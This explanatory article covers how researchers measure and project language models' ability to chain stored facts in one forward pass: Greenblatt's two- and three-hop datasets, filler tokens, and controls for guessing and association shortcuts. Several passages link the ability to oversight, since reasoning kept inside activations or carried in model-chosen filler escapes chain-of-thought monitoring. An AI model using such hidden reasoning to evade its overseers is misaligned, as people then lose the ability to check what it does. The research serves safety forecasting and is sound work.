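# Projecting how well future language models will chain stored facts in a single forward pass

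## What it means to chain facts in one forward pass

Multi-hop recall is a language model's ability to answer a question by combining two or more facts that it learned in training and that the question doesn't state. Models do this well when they can write out the steps and much worse when they have to answer immediately. This gap tends to be smaller for larger and newer models, and a projection would extend that trend.

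A language model splits text into short chunks called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name may take several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and passes these states up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by a feed-forward step, which updates each token's state separately. Every layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the facts the model has learned are stored somewhere in those weights. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied six open models with between 32 and 80 layers.

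A forward pass runs the input once through all of a model's layers to produce the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs another pass over the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the whole reply as one large circuit made of copies of the model, each connected to the tokens that earlier copies produced.

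Chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A no-CoT test requires the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The answer may span several tokens, but the forward pass that produces the first token must largely determine the whole answer. For example, if the answer is a chemical element and its first token is "Rad", only radium and radon remain possible. Testers have to enforce the no-CoT condition because instruction-tuned models tend to reason in writing unless the prompt discourages it.

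### One question by hand

Answering the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two lookups. The first finds that Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the second finds that element 86 is radon. Each is a hop, meaning one fact lookup in a chain where each lookup after the first needs the previous result. The number 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops. It does not appear in the question or, under the no-CoT condition, in the reply.

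The vocabulary comes largely from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, whose running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge. They write a fact as a function from one entity to another, so that a two-hop question asks for

r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

Here e₁ is Tesla, r₁ is "age at death", r₂ is "element with this atomic number" and e₃ is radon. The bridge entity is e₂ = r₁(e₁) = 86. Each fact can also be tested separately, by asking "At what age did Tesla die?" or "What element has atomic number 86?" When researchers in this field write that a model knows a fact, they mean only that it correctly answers the question about that fact.

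A model can get a joined question wrong because it is missing a fact. Suppose the question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died in January 1943, before his July birthday, so a model that has not stored his age and subtracts 1856 from 1943 gets 87 instead of 86 and answers francium. It joined the two steps correctly but started from the wrong number. The more interesting failure is a model that answers 86 when asked for the age and radon when asked for element 86, but still gets the joined question wrong.

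Language models often get every step of a question right but the combination wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the compositionality gap, an earlier group's term for how often a model gets the combination wrong on questions where it gets every step right. On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion weights) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Each increase in size helped less than the last, and the paper found no improvement between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one.

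### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Suppose a model with 32 layers is given the Tesla question. The words "element has atomic number" come before the name, and attention only carries information forward in the text, so nothing about Tesla can reach the states of those words. The early layers retrieve his age, 86, at the end of the phrase "the age at which Tesla died", say by layer 10. Attention then copies it to the last token of the question, where the model has to produce its answer, say by layer 15. Only then can the model look up element 86, and only layers 16 to 32 are left. If the weights that turn 86 into radon are in layer 8, the model can't use them, because layer 8 ran before the model had retrieved 86.

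The same model can name element 86 when asked directly. The number is in the text, so every layer can use it. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact when it works out the subject only halfway through its layers, even if it recalls the same fact when the question states the subject.

Biran and colleagues studied this process in real models by copying the internal state of one token at one layer into a different prompt and letting the model write out which entity that state describes. In questions that the models got right, the bridge entity mostly became readable in early layers and the final answer in later ones. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the bridge first showed up at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong, which fits the idea that failures come from resolving the bridge too late. In two of the six models, though, the bridge showed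 up slightly earlier in the failures.

In a more direct test, the researchers took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so that the model used some of its layers twice. Depending on the model and on which token they patched, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the questions that the model had failed despite having both facts stored. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, the patch added no new knowledge, so in those cases what the model needed was already in its weights, in layers that had run too early.

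Training can produce the same failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small 8-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were used in two-hop training questions. On new two-hop questions, the models did well when the second lookup needed one of those facts, but stayed near chance when it needed one of the others, however long the training ran.

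Two-hop questions can fail because the upper layers get no practice at looking up facts. Given "element 86" in the text, the lower layers do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only convert the internal state for "radon" into an output word. When the bridge entity of a two-hop question appears at layer 5, the upper layers convert it into a word instead of retrieving the next fact. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the upper layers further on the neglected facts, presented as internal states rather than words, and accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially. We can't infer from an 8-layer model trained on symbolic data how often this happens in a model trained on much of the internet, where facts appear together in many ways. But the result shows that training on more isolated facts does not necessarily fix the problem.

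Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found that internal features for Texas, the bridge between the two facts, were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these features with California's, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the pair Dallas and Austin would not respond like that. However, this is one well-worn question, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

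A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, without making the hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked a small Llama 3 model for the birth year of a film's director and, in the cases it got right, found no readable trace of the director before the year. The model seems to have gone straight from film to year. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that with three or four hops the final answer often becomes readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entities it supposedly depends on. They interpret this as a broad early recall of likely answers, which later layers then choose among. They saw no such inversion in two-hop questions, so the layer-by-layer account is better supported for the Tesla question than for a chain of four.

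Writing the bridge entity down removes the difficulty. Once the model has produced the token "86", the next forward pass starts at layer 1 with 86 in its input, and the model only has to answer the easy question about element 86. It can use all its layers for this, including those that ran too early the first time. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe written reasoning as working memory and point out that it is the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones. Without it, the number of layers limits how many dependent lookups a model can do.

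Models can be much less accurate at chaining facts without chain-of-thought (CoT). In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o two-hop questions whose individual facts it could recall. It answered 92.8% correctly with CoT and 7.6% without.

### Counting what a model gets right

That 7.6% measures latent composability, the share of multi-hop questions that a model answers correctly without CoT, among those whose single facts it knows. Raw accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

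Suppose an older model answers 100 two-hop questions without CoT and gets 40 right, a raw accuracy of 40%. The tester then asks for each fact separately and finds that the model knows both facts needed for 60 of the questions. Of the 40 right answers, 36 are to those 60 questions. The other four must come from luck or loose association, since the model lacks at least one of the facts needed.

Next, the tester checks for guessing by asking each question again, first with the name removed ("the age at which the person died") and then with the whole phrase removed. The model still gives the right answer to 12 of the 36 questions it got right before, so it evidently did not need the name for those. Yang and colleagues drop such questions from both the right answers and the total, which leaves 24 right answers out of 48 questions, a latent composability of 50%.

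Now a newer model takes the same test:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 50 |
| Raw accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Questions where it knows both facts | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, dropped as guessable | 12 | 10 |
| Questions that count | 48 | 80 |
| Right answers among them | 24 | 40 |
| Latent composability | 50% | 50% |

The newer model scores ten points higher on raw accuracy only because it has learned more facts, and it is no better at chaining them. Someone who plotted raw accuracy would mistake this gain in knowledge for better reasoning.

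Latent composability also has a weakness, because it scores each model on a slightly different set of questions. The newer model's score is based on 80 questions, and the ones that only it qualifies for may well involve more obscure facts. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute a comparative version, restricted to questions where every model being compared knows both facts and none can guess the answer. Raw accuracy is still the better guide to how a model will perform when someone uses it.

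The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of formula. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, GPT-4o had a compositionality gap of 49%, so it combined the steps correctly in about half the cases where it could do each one alone. The same model scored 7.6% in Yang and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different prompts and tasks (one task was to add 100 and double the result), and only Yang and colleagues screened for guessing and for names that appear together in training text.

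### What a projection consists of

To make a projection, forecasters first measure a quantity, such as latent composability on a fixed set of two-hop questions, for several models under the same conditions. They then plot the scores against release date, number of weights or training compute, and fit a curve. A curve over release dates forecasts the year in which models will reach a given score, while a curve over size forecasts the score of a model of a given size, whenever it is built. A rising straight line would eventually pass 100%, so the curve has to bend somewhere, and data from only a few models may not be enough to locate the bend.

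An overseer can learn a lot from what a model writes down while it works, but Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require this writing as models become able to do more inside their activations. A forecast of this ability would give developers and regulators some idea of how soon that will matter, and for what kind of task.

Finally, a projection must assume that some things stay fixed, and the largest of these is usually the architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest chain of computation a model can run between one readable token and the next. Across open-weight models, this length closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. They expect slow growth to continue as long as developers only scale up standard transformers. Designs that feed unreadable internal states back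 into the model could make the chain much longer, and a curve fitted to today's models would not predict that increase.

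## Collecting measurements that can be compared

Scores belong on one trend line only if researchers measured the same quantity, on the same questions and under the same conditions. Few of the measurements published up to early 2026 meet that standard. In one study GPT-4o rarely combined facts it knew, and in another it did so about half the time. A line that took its older point from the first study and its newer point from the second would climb steeply even if the models had not changed.

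### Early results on model size

Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, found that it did not shrink as models grew. Yang and colleagues, restating this result in February 2024, explain that larger models improved faster on single questions than on joined ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick, however, saw the gap shrink across the Llama 3 family. They and Press's group tested different models on different questions, so both results can be right, but the measurements can't be combined into one series.

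The February 2024 study ran 45,595 two-hop prompts through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. To test the first hop, it compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about a different song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was easier to read from the model's internal state with the original prompt. By chance this would happen half the time. At the best layer it happened 71% of the time in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 78% in the largest.

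For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the model's internal state to make Stevie Wonder easier to read from it, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did so 64%, 65% and 61% of the time, again against a chance level of 50%. So the larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that to find his mother. Yang and colleagues thought this might point to a basic limit in the architecture or the training.

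These percentages can't be plotted on the same trend line as accuracy scores, because they measure how often an internal signal moves in the expected direction. A model could score high on this measure but answer most of the questions wrong. The study is still useful because it suggests that the two hops may improve at different rates.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops, and found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. This result concerns what a small model can learn from controlled data, so it isn't a data point for GPT-4 or Gemini. Other researchers have fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, which guards against shortcuts because no earlier text can have paired those facts. But models chain such facts much less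 well than facts they learned in pretraining, so these scores also need a separate trend line. SOCRATES, the shortcut-controlled dataset behind GPT-4o's 7.6%, is closer to what a forecaster needs, though its questions and scoring rule also differ from those of other tests.

### Chains built from numbers

The most useful series of measurements comes from Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) measured how well models solve mathematics problems without CoT. In January 2026, Greenblatt published a second set of experiments, on chains of facts.

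Every chain passes through a whole number. The first lookup might give an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The next lookup can use that number to find an element by atomic number, a state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus the number. A further lookup can go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the prizewinner to a date of birth. If the result is another number, the chain can continue.

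The Tesla question has two hops. One three-hop question asks for the birth year of the Best Actress winner for a film released in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of gold. Gold is element 79, Sally Field won for a 1979 film, and she was born in 1946. Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly without writing anything first. Adding 1900 and 79 does not count as a hop, so some questions require a little arithmetic as well as lookups.

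Numbers are convenient because they connect unrelated facts. Few texts about gold would mention Sally Field, so a model is unlikely to have stored the pair. Greenblatt also excluded questions that used the same kind of step twice, such as asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen, and questions that used phrases like "the 17th US president". Models have seen that phrase beside Andrew Johnson's name so often that they may treat it as another way of writing the name, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

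A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Greenblatt chose question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most likely one would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same limit to the intermediate values. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low on the two-hop questions, which suggests the precaution worked.

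Two further checks used Claude Opus 4.5. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and more than 95% at every chain length. Its errors looked like model mistakes rather than faulty questions, so 96.8% is a practical ceiling for the test. When asked for each fact separately, it got 99.7% right.

The single-fact check matters because Greenblatt reports raw accuracy, not latent composability. If a model knows 99.7% of the facts, it should know both facts in about 99.4% of two-hop questions, so the two measures are nearly equal. But the check covers only Opus 4.5. GPT-4 may well know fewer of these facts, which would explain part of the accuracy gap between it and newer models. Greenblatt suspects, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro is much better than Opus 4 at recalling obscure facts about award winners.

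In the table of main results, "filler" means the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. For a wider comparison of models, Greenblatt reported each model's results from whichever of three set-ups worked best: the plain question, the question with filler, or the question repeated five times. GPT-4's scores appear to come from that comparison.

| Model | Released | Set-up | Two hops | Three hops |
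|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Best of three | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Filler | 60% | 34% |

Guessing distorts the low scores most. Suppose a model truly chains a share p of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its score is then

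s = p + (1 − p)g, so p = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 5%, its upper limit, GPT-4's two-hop score falls from 9.7% to 4.9%, while Gemini 3 Pro's falls only from 60% to 57.9%. These are the largest corrections consistent with the data, and the true guessing rate is probably lower than 5%. But we can't tell from this test whether GPT-4 chained facts on one question in ten or one in twenty, so a curve that depends on its exact score will be unreliable.

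The three-hop scores are even less informative, because only Gemini 3 Pro is clearly above the guessing level. GPT-4 is at that level, and Opus 4 is barely above it, even with filler.

At four hops, every model that Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. To reach the answer to one question, Florida, a model had to recall that Che Guevara died at 39, that Elizabeth Taylor won Best Actress at the 39th Academy Awards, that she was born on the 27th of February, and that Florida was the 27th state to join the union. Since no model could answer four-hop questions reliably, the results show only that the ability had not appeared by a certain date, and they give no trend to project.

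Newer models did not always do better on these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which came out six months earlier. On the competition mathematics problems in Greenblatt's December experiments, Opus 4.5 did better, scoring 45.2% to Opus 4's 37.0%, both without CoT or filler. So a general gain in unwritten reasoning does not guarantee a gain in chaining facts. Opus 4.5 is also cheaper to use, which might mean that it is smaller, but Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes. Before fitting a trend line, a forecaster has to decide whether to include every model or only the best one at each date, because the second choice excludes Opus 4.5.

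### Questions that look similar but measure something else

Greenblatt also tested sums of facts, prompted by two questions that the AI researcher Leo Gao posted on the prediction site Manifold in January 2023. Both were about whether models would still fail to combine facts without CoT. The easier question is about adding the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. The harder one is about naming the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

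Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the problem appeared five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. In a sum, the model doesn't need one fact to look up the other, so it can retrieve both at once and add them.

The harder question also asks the model to name the element, which it can't look up until it has the total. On a set of such questions, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36.0%. The number of facts is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a trend line should not combine results from sums and chains.

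The same experiment shows why one famous question is a poor measure of this ability. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro named the element in Gao's question (lead, number 82) about 80% of the time, more than twice its average on the wider set. The question uses an unusually easy fact, that a cube has six faces. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts, which on its own would have suggested that the model could never do this kind of task.

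Greenblatt's last variation put the facts into the prompt. Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of every Nobel physics laureate by year, and only had to look up one entry after another. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 can therefore take four dependent steps in a pass, and near-chance scores on four-hop recall come from difficulty with steps that draw on facts in the weights. Scores with the facts in the prompt would be far too high to include in a trend line for multi-hop recall.

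### Filler, repeats and worked examples

Testers commonly help a model that isn't allowed to reason in writing by adding filler after the question, repeating the question, or showing the model some solved questions first. Each of these can change the scores by more than the difference between two generations of models.

Filler tokens carry no content. Greenblatt tells the model to expect them, then includes a count from 1 up to some number in the prompt before the model has to answer. On two-hop questions, counting to 300 raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 46% to 60%.

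This is a recent ability. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported that filler did not improve the scores of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. They warned that larger models might differ, and they were right. Claude Opus 3 was the first model in the December experiments to show a measurable gain from this kind of help. The table below shows scores on 907 mostly easy competition problems.

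| Model | Plain question | Question five times | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

Filler doesn't help the older models but raises the stronger ones' scores by several points, so including it makes the projected trend steeper. On the two-hop questions, scores rise by about 50 points from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro if Gemini has filler and by 36 points if it does not.

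The filler tokens themselves produced the gain, not the wording of the prompt. A reader of Greenblatt's December post had suggested that a model told it has "extra space to process the problem" might treat the problem differently, so Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. The model scored 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler that wasn't there, almost the same as with the plain question. It scored 50.4% when the filler was included without explanation and 51.1% when the filler was described as a distraction. The content of the filler hardly mattered, since rows of dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting. Very long filler often made scores worse.

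Repeating the question helps about as much as adding filler, and weaker models tend to benefit more from it. One likely reason is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a second copy of the Tesla question, the words "element has atomic number" can attend to the name in the first copy.

Worked examples do more than teach the format. Greenblatt normally showed ten solved problems, written as earlier turns of the conversation. On sums of facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no examples and the question stated once. It scored 84.7% with no examples and the question stated five times, and 85.7% with both examples and repeats. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats can substitute for examples. Scores from a bare prompt and a ten-example prompt may therefore differ by 20 points for the same model on the same questions.

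### Keeping Gemini from reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro's result is the highest in the series and also the least certain. Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and wrote the start of Gemini's reply in advance to make it answer immediately. Giving the model twenty solved examples made it much less likely to reason. Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong.

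The odd format of this workaround may confuse the model and lower its score. The model may also sometimes reason anyway while OpenRouter fails to pass the reasoning back, which would make the score too high. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate at a bit less than 10%.

Hidden reasoning probably had only a small effect on the scores. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and lifting that limit did not change the scores much. Gemini also stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which it probably would have solved with hidden reasoning.

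The December results show how easily the method can fail. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while stating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. Some filler and repeat settings make Gemini return reasoning far more often, and if each such reply counts as an error, the score drops for reasons unrelated to ability. For this reason, Greenblatt left Gemini out of the charts that vary the amount of filler on chained questions. A forecaster should keep the Gemini 3 Pro point but also fit the curve without it, because a large change would mean the projection depends mostly on one workaround.

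### Does an answer after filler still come from one forward pass?

A reader argued in a comment on Redwood Research's blog that filler before an answer, such as counting to 300, apparently allows a rudimentary form of serial thinking, because each token leaves stored values for later tokens to use. If so, scores with filler would not measure what a model can do in one pass.

The model does use the stored values. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions that add a remembered fact to a given number, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On questions such as the last letter of an Indian state capital's name, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect, because a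 token can't use words that come after it.

They then read the model's internal states at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two remembered numbers, the first number was readable at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum became readable in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

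To check that the model relied on this content, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the remembered fact and copied the stored values at the filler positions from one question to the other. The answer matching the copied values rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. An automatic method using only the model's internal states recovered the intermediate values with 82% to 94% accuracy. These figures may be much lower for other tasks and models, because the tasks tested had simple, nameable steps and the models were under no pressure to hide them.

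So the model computes something at the filler positions, but the argument that this gives it more steps in a row fails. The tester fixes the filler in advance, so the software can run the question and the filler through the layers together in one pass. A filler position at layer 12 can use what another position has worked out by layer 11, but nothing from layer 30 can return to layer 1, however many filler positions there are.

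The theory of circuit depth gives the same answer in numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the longest chain of computation in Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, for an input of T tokens:

depth = 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives a depth of about 11,521. Adding 300 filler tokens raises it to about 11,529, an increase of less than 0.1%. Depth grows with the logarithm of prompt length because attention sums contributions from all earlier tokens, and a computer can add T numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that a standard transformer with internal states 4,000 numbers wide would less than double in depth if its input grew from one token to a billion.

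CoT avoids this limit because the model chooses the tokens, so writing "86" makes that result available to the first layer. The "17" in a filler count to 300 contains no information about Tesla. Brauer and colleagues compared filler and CoT in DeepSeek V3 on chained equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. With CoT, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

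Filler can still help with questions that need sequential steps. The extra positions give the model more room to work in parallel. For example, it might make the same lookup several times and settle on the most common result, or prepare answers for several possible bridge entities before it knows which one it needs. Either would let the model use its existing layers better. These explanations are conjectures, and the decoding work did not test them on chains like Greenblatt's.

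An answer given after fixed filler counts as the product of one forward pass. Greenblatt agrees, and argues that the score with filler is more relevant to safety because a model in real use usually has plenty of tokens it could use for unwritten reasoning. That is a good reason to report the score with filler, but it measures something different from the score without filler, so the two should be separate lines.

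The case is less clear when the model writes the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, and it produced the filler as instructed in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. If the filler is always the same 25 dots, it is equivalent to filler typed by the tester. If the model can choose how many dots to write, or which symbols, its choice can carry information from its last layer back to its first. A tester who wants to measure a single pass should therefore fix the filler in advance.

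### A checklist for admitting a data point

By these standards, the scores up to early 2026 that can be compared are the two-hop scores on Greenblatt's dataset, split into one series with filler and one without. Scores from later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are more useful for testing the curve than for fitting it. A new score should pass the following checks before it is added to either series.

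1. The questions come from the same dataset or the same generator, with the same mix of templates, and they have not been posted where a model could train on them. Greenblatt keeps the dataset offline and publishes only the code that generates it.
2. The model has to recall the facts from its weights. Facts supplied in the prompt or taught by fine-tuning need a separate line.
3. Each lookup after the first depends on the one before. Sums of separate facts do not qualify.
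4. The tester has asked this model for the single facts too. A check on some other model is not enough.
5. The tester has measured the score with CoT on the same questions. If it is far below 96.8%, either the questions have become faulty or the model lacks the facts.
6. The score is clearly above the guessing rate. A score below about 10% can show that a model was weak, but its exact value should carry little weight in a fit.
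7. The reply begins with the answer, and there is evidence that no hidden reasoning took place, such as a tight limit on reply length and near-chance scores on longer chains. If the tester had to use a workaround, as with Gemini, the point carries a flag and the forecaster also fits the curve without it.
8. The number of worked examples, the number of repeats and the filler match those of the other points. If the tester tried several set-ups and kept the best, every model on the line needs the same treatment, and the losing scores should be available too.
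9. The report of the score gives the exact model version, its release date and the number of questions. On 300 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points between two models could easily be noise.
10. The forecaster decided which models would count before seeing their scores. Opus 4.5 stays on a line that covers all models even though it spoils the upward trend.

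## Removing shortcuts and seeing how the trend changes

Two models' scores on the same questions under the same conditions may not be comparable, because one model may get more of its score from shortcuts than the other. Shortcuts then distort the slope of a trend as well as its height.

### Two ways to be right without making the hops

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", adapted from Yang and colleagues, has two hops. Johansson was born in 1984, and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But she is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in a great deal of text. A model that has linked the two, even from documents that never mention the Olympics, can answer correctly without using 1984. This is called an association shortcut, and it can form whenever the head entity, the one that the question names, shares training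 documents with the answer.

A guessing shortcut needs no such link. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess for a model that doesn't know which year a question refers to. A question's wording can also suggest the answer. If a question asks for the capital of the country where someone named Giovanni Rossi was born, the name alone makes "Rome" a good guess.

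Ablation, or asking the question again with a piece missing, catches guesses like these but misses many association shortcuts. Removing the name also removes the cue for the association, so the model fails the shortened question and the tester keeps a question that the model answered by shortcut. Keeping the name and removing the relation catches strong associations but can miss weak ones. To remove association shortcuts, a tester has to search the training text.

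### How SOCRATES removes both

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to limit shortcuts, and tested 41 models on it. To deal with associations, they searched 4.8 billion documents of the kind that models train on and excluded questions whose head entity and answer appeared together. They used ablation to deal with guesses. They compared models only on the questions that counted for all of them.

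The last step makes the shared set of questions depend on which models are compared. Adding a small, old model removes every question for which it lacks a fact, which leaves the better-known facts and changes every other model's score. A forecaster who adds a model to the trend line therefore has to recompute all the earlier points.

The document search also relies on a substitute for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI does not publish. A pair that never appears together in the 4.8 billion documents may still have appeared together in that data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised under this title in September 2025) that filtering at this scale is too difficult to settle how much of a model's success comes from memory.

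On this test, GPT-4o scored 7.6% without CoT and 92.8% with it. Without the controls, scores were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also found that 85% of an earlier dataset was open to shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes from a nearly threefold drop that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. That conclusion goes a little far, because the filter removes every question that is open to a shortcut, including any on which the model may have made both hops.

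Latent composability also varied widely around the average. It was about 83% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. A model with those two scores would get 14% on a test with one country question for every nine year questions, and 45% on a test with equal numbers of each. A single figure for two-hop ability therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test.

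Practice during training may explain much of the difference. The small models that Zhang and colleagues trained could use a fact for the second hop only if some training question had already used it that way. Similarly, a standard transformer trained from scratch in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) answered at most 1.2% of the questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes similar failures for people that a model knew only from single facts. Ordinary text often uses a country as a bridge, as in "the capital of her native country", and probably uses a year that way much less often. This difference is consistent with the gap between 83% and 6%, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the gap.

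Most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions seem to use a number as the bridge, though some use a US state or an award winner. Overall, they resemble the year questions in SOCRATES more than the country questions, so a trend line fitted to them mainly tracks a kind of chaining that was very weak in 2024. The best models were already scoring near the top of the scale on country questions, which would have left a trend line for those little room to rise.

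All the SOCRATES figures describe models available in late 2024. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, or 60% with filler, which suggests that the SOCRATES figures badly understate what the best models can now do. They are still the most careful estimate of how far shortcuts can inflate a score.

### How shortcuts bend a trend line

Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 2%, 8% and 30% of a set of two-hop questions by joining the facts. They answer 15%, 20% and 25% of the rest correctly through shortcuts, a rate that rises because larger models have learned more associations and guess better. If p is the share of questions answered by joining the facts and g is the shortcut success rate on the rest, the observed score is p + (1 − p)g, the same formula as for guessing.

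| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really joins the facts (p) | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Shortcut success on the rest (g) | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Observed score | 17% | 26% | 48% |
| Right answers that came from shortcuts | 88% | 70% | 37% |

The ability itself roughly quadruples at each step, while the observed score grows by a factor of 1.6 and then 1.8. A forecaster who sees only the observed scores would conclude that the first model was already fairly good at chaining facts, when it could hardly do it at all.

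The shortcut rate has to be measured separately for each model. Dividing every observed score by three, the factor from SOCRATES, gives 6%, 9% and 16%, which is the same gradual rise at a lower level. The right divisors in this example are about 8, 3 and 1.6. Applying the first model's 15% shortcut rate to all three models gives corrected scores of 2%, 13% and 38%, which makes the second model look much better than it is.

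Shortcuts can make scores rise from model to model even if the models get no better at joining facts. Suppose three models each join the facts in 5% of questions, and shortcuts give the right answer in 10%, 20% and 30% of the remaining questions. Their scores would be 14.5%, 24% and 33.5%.

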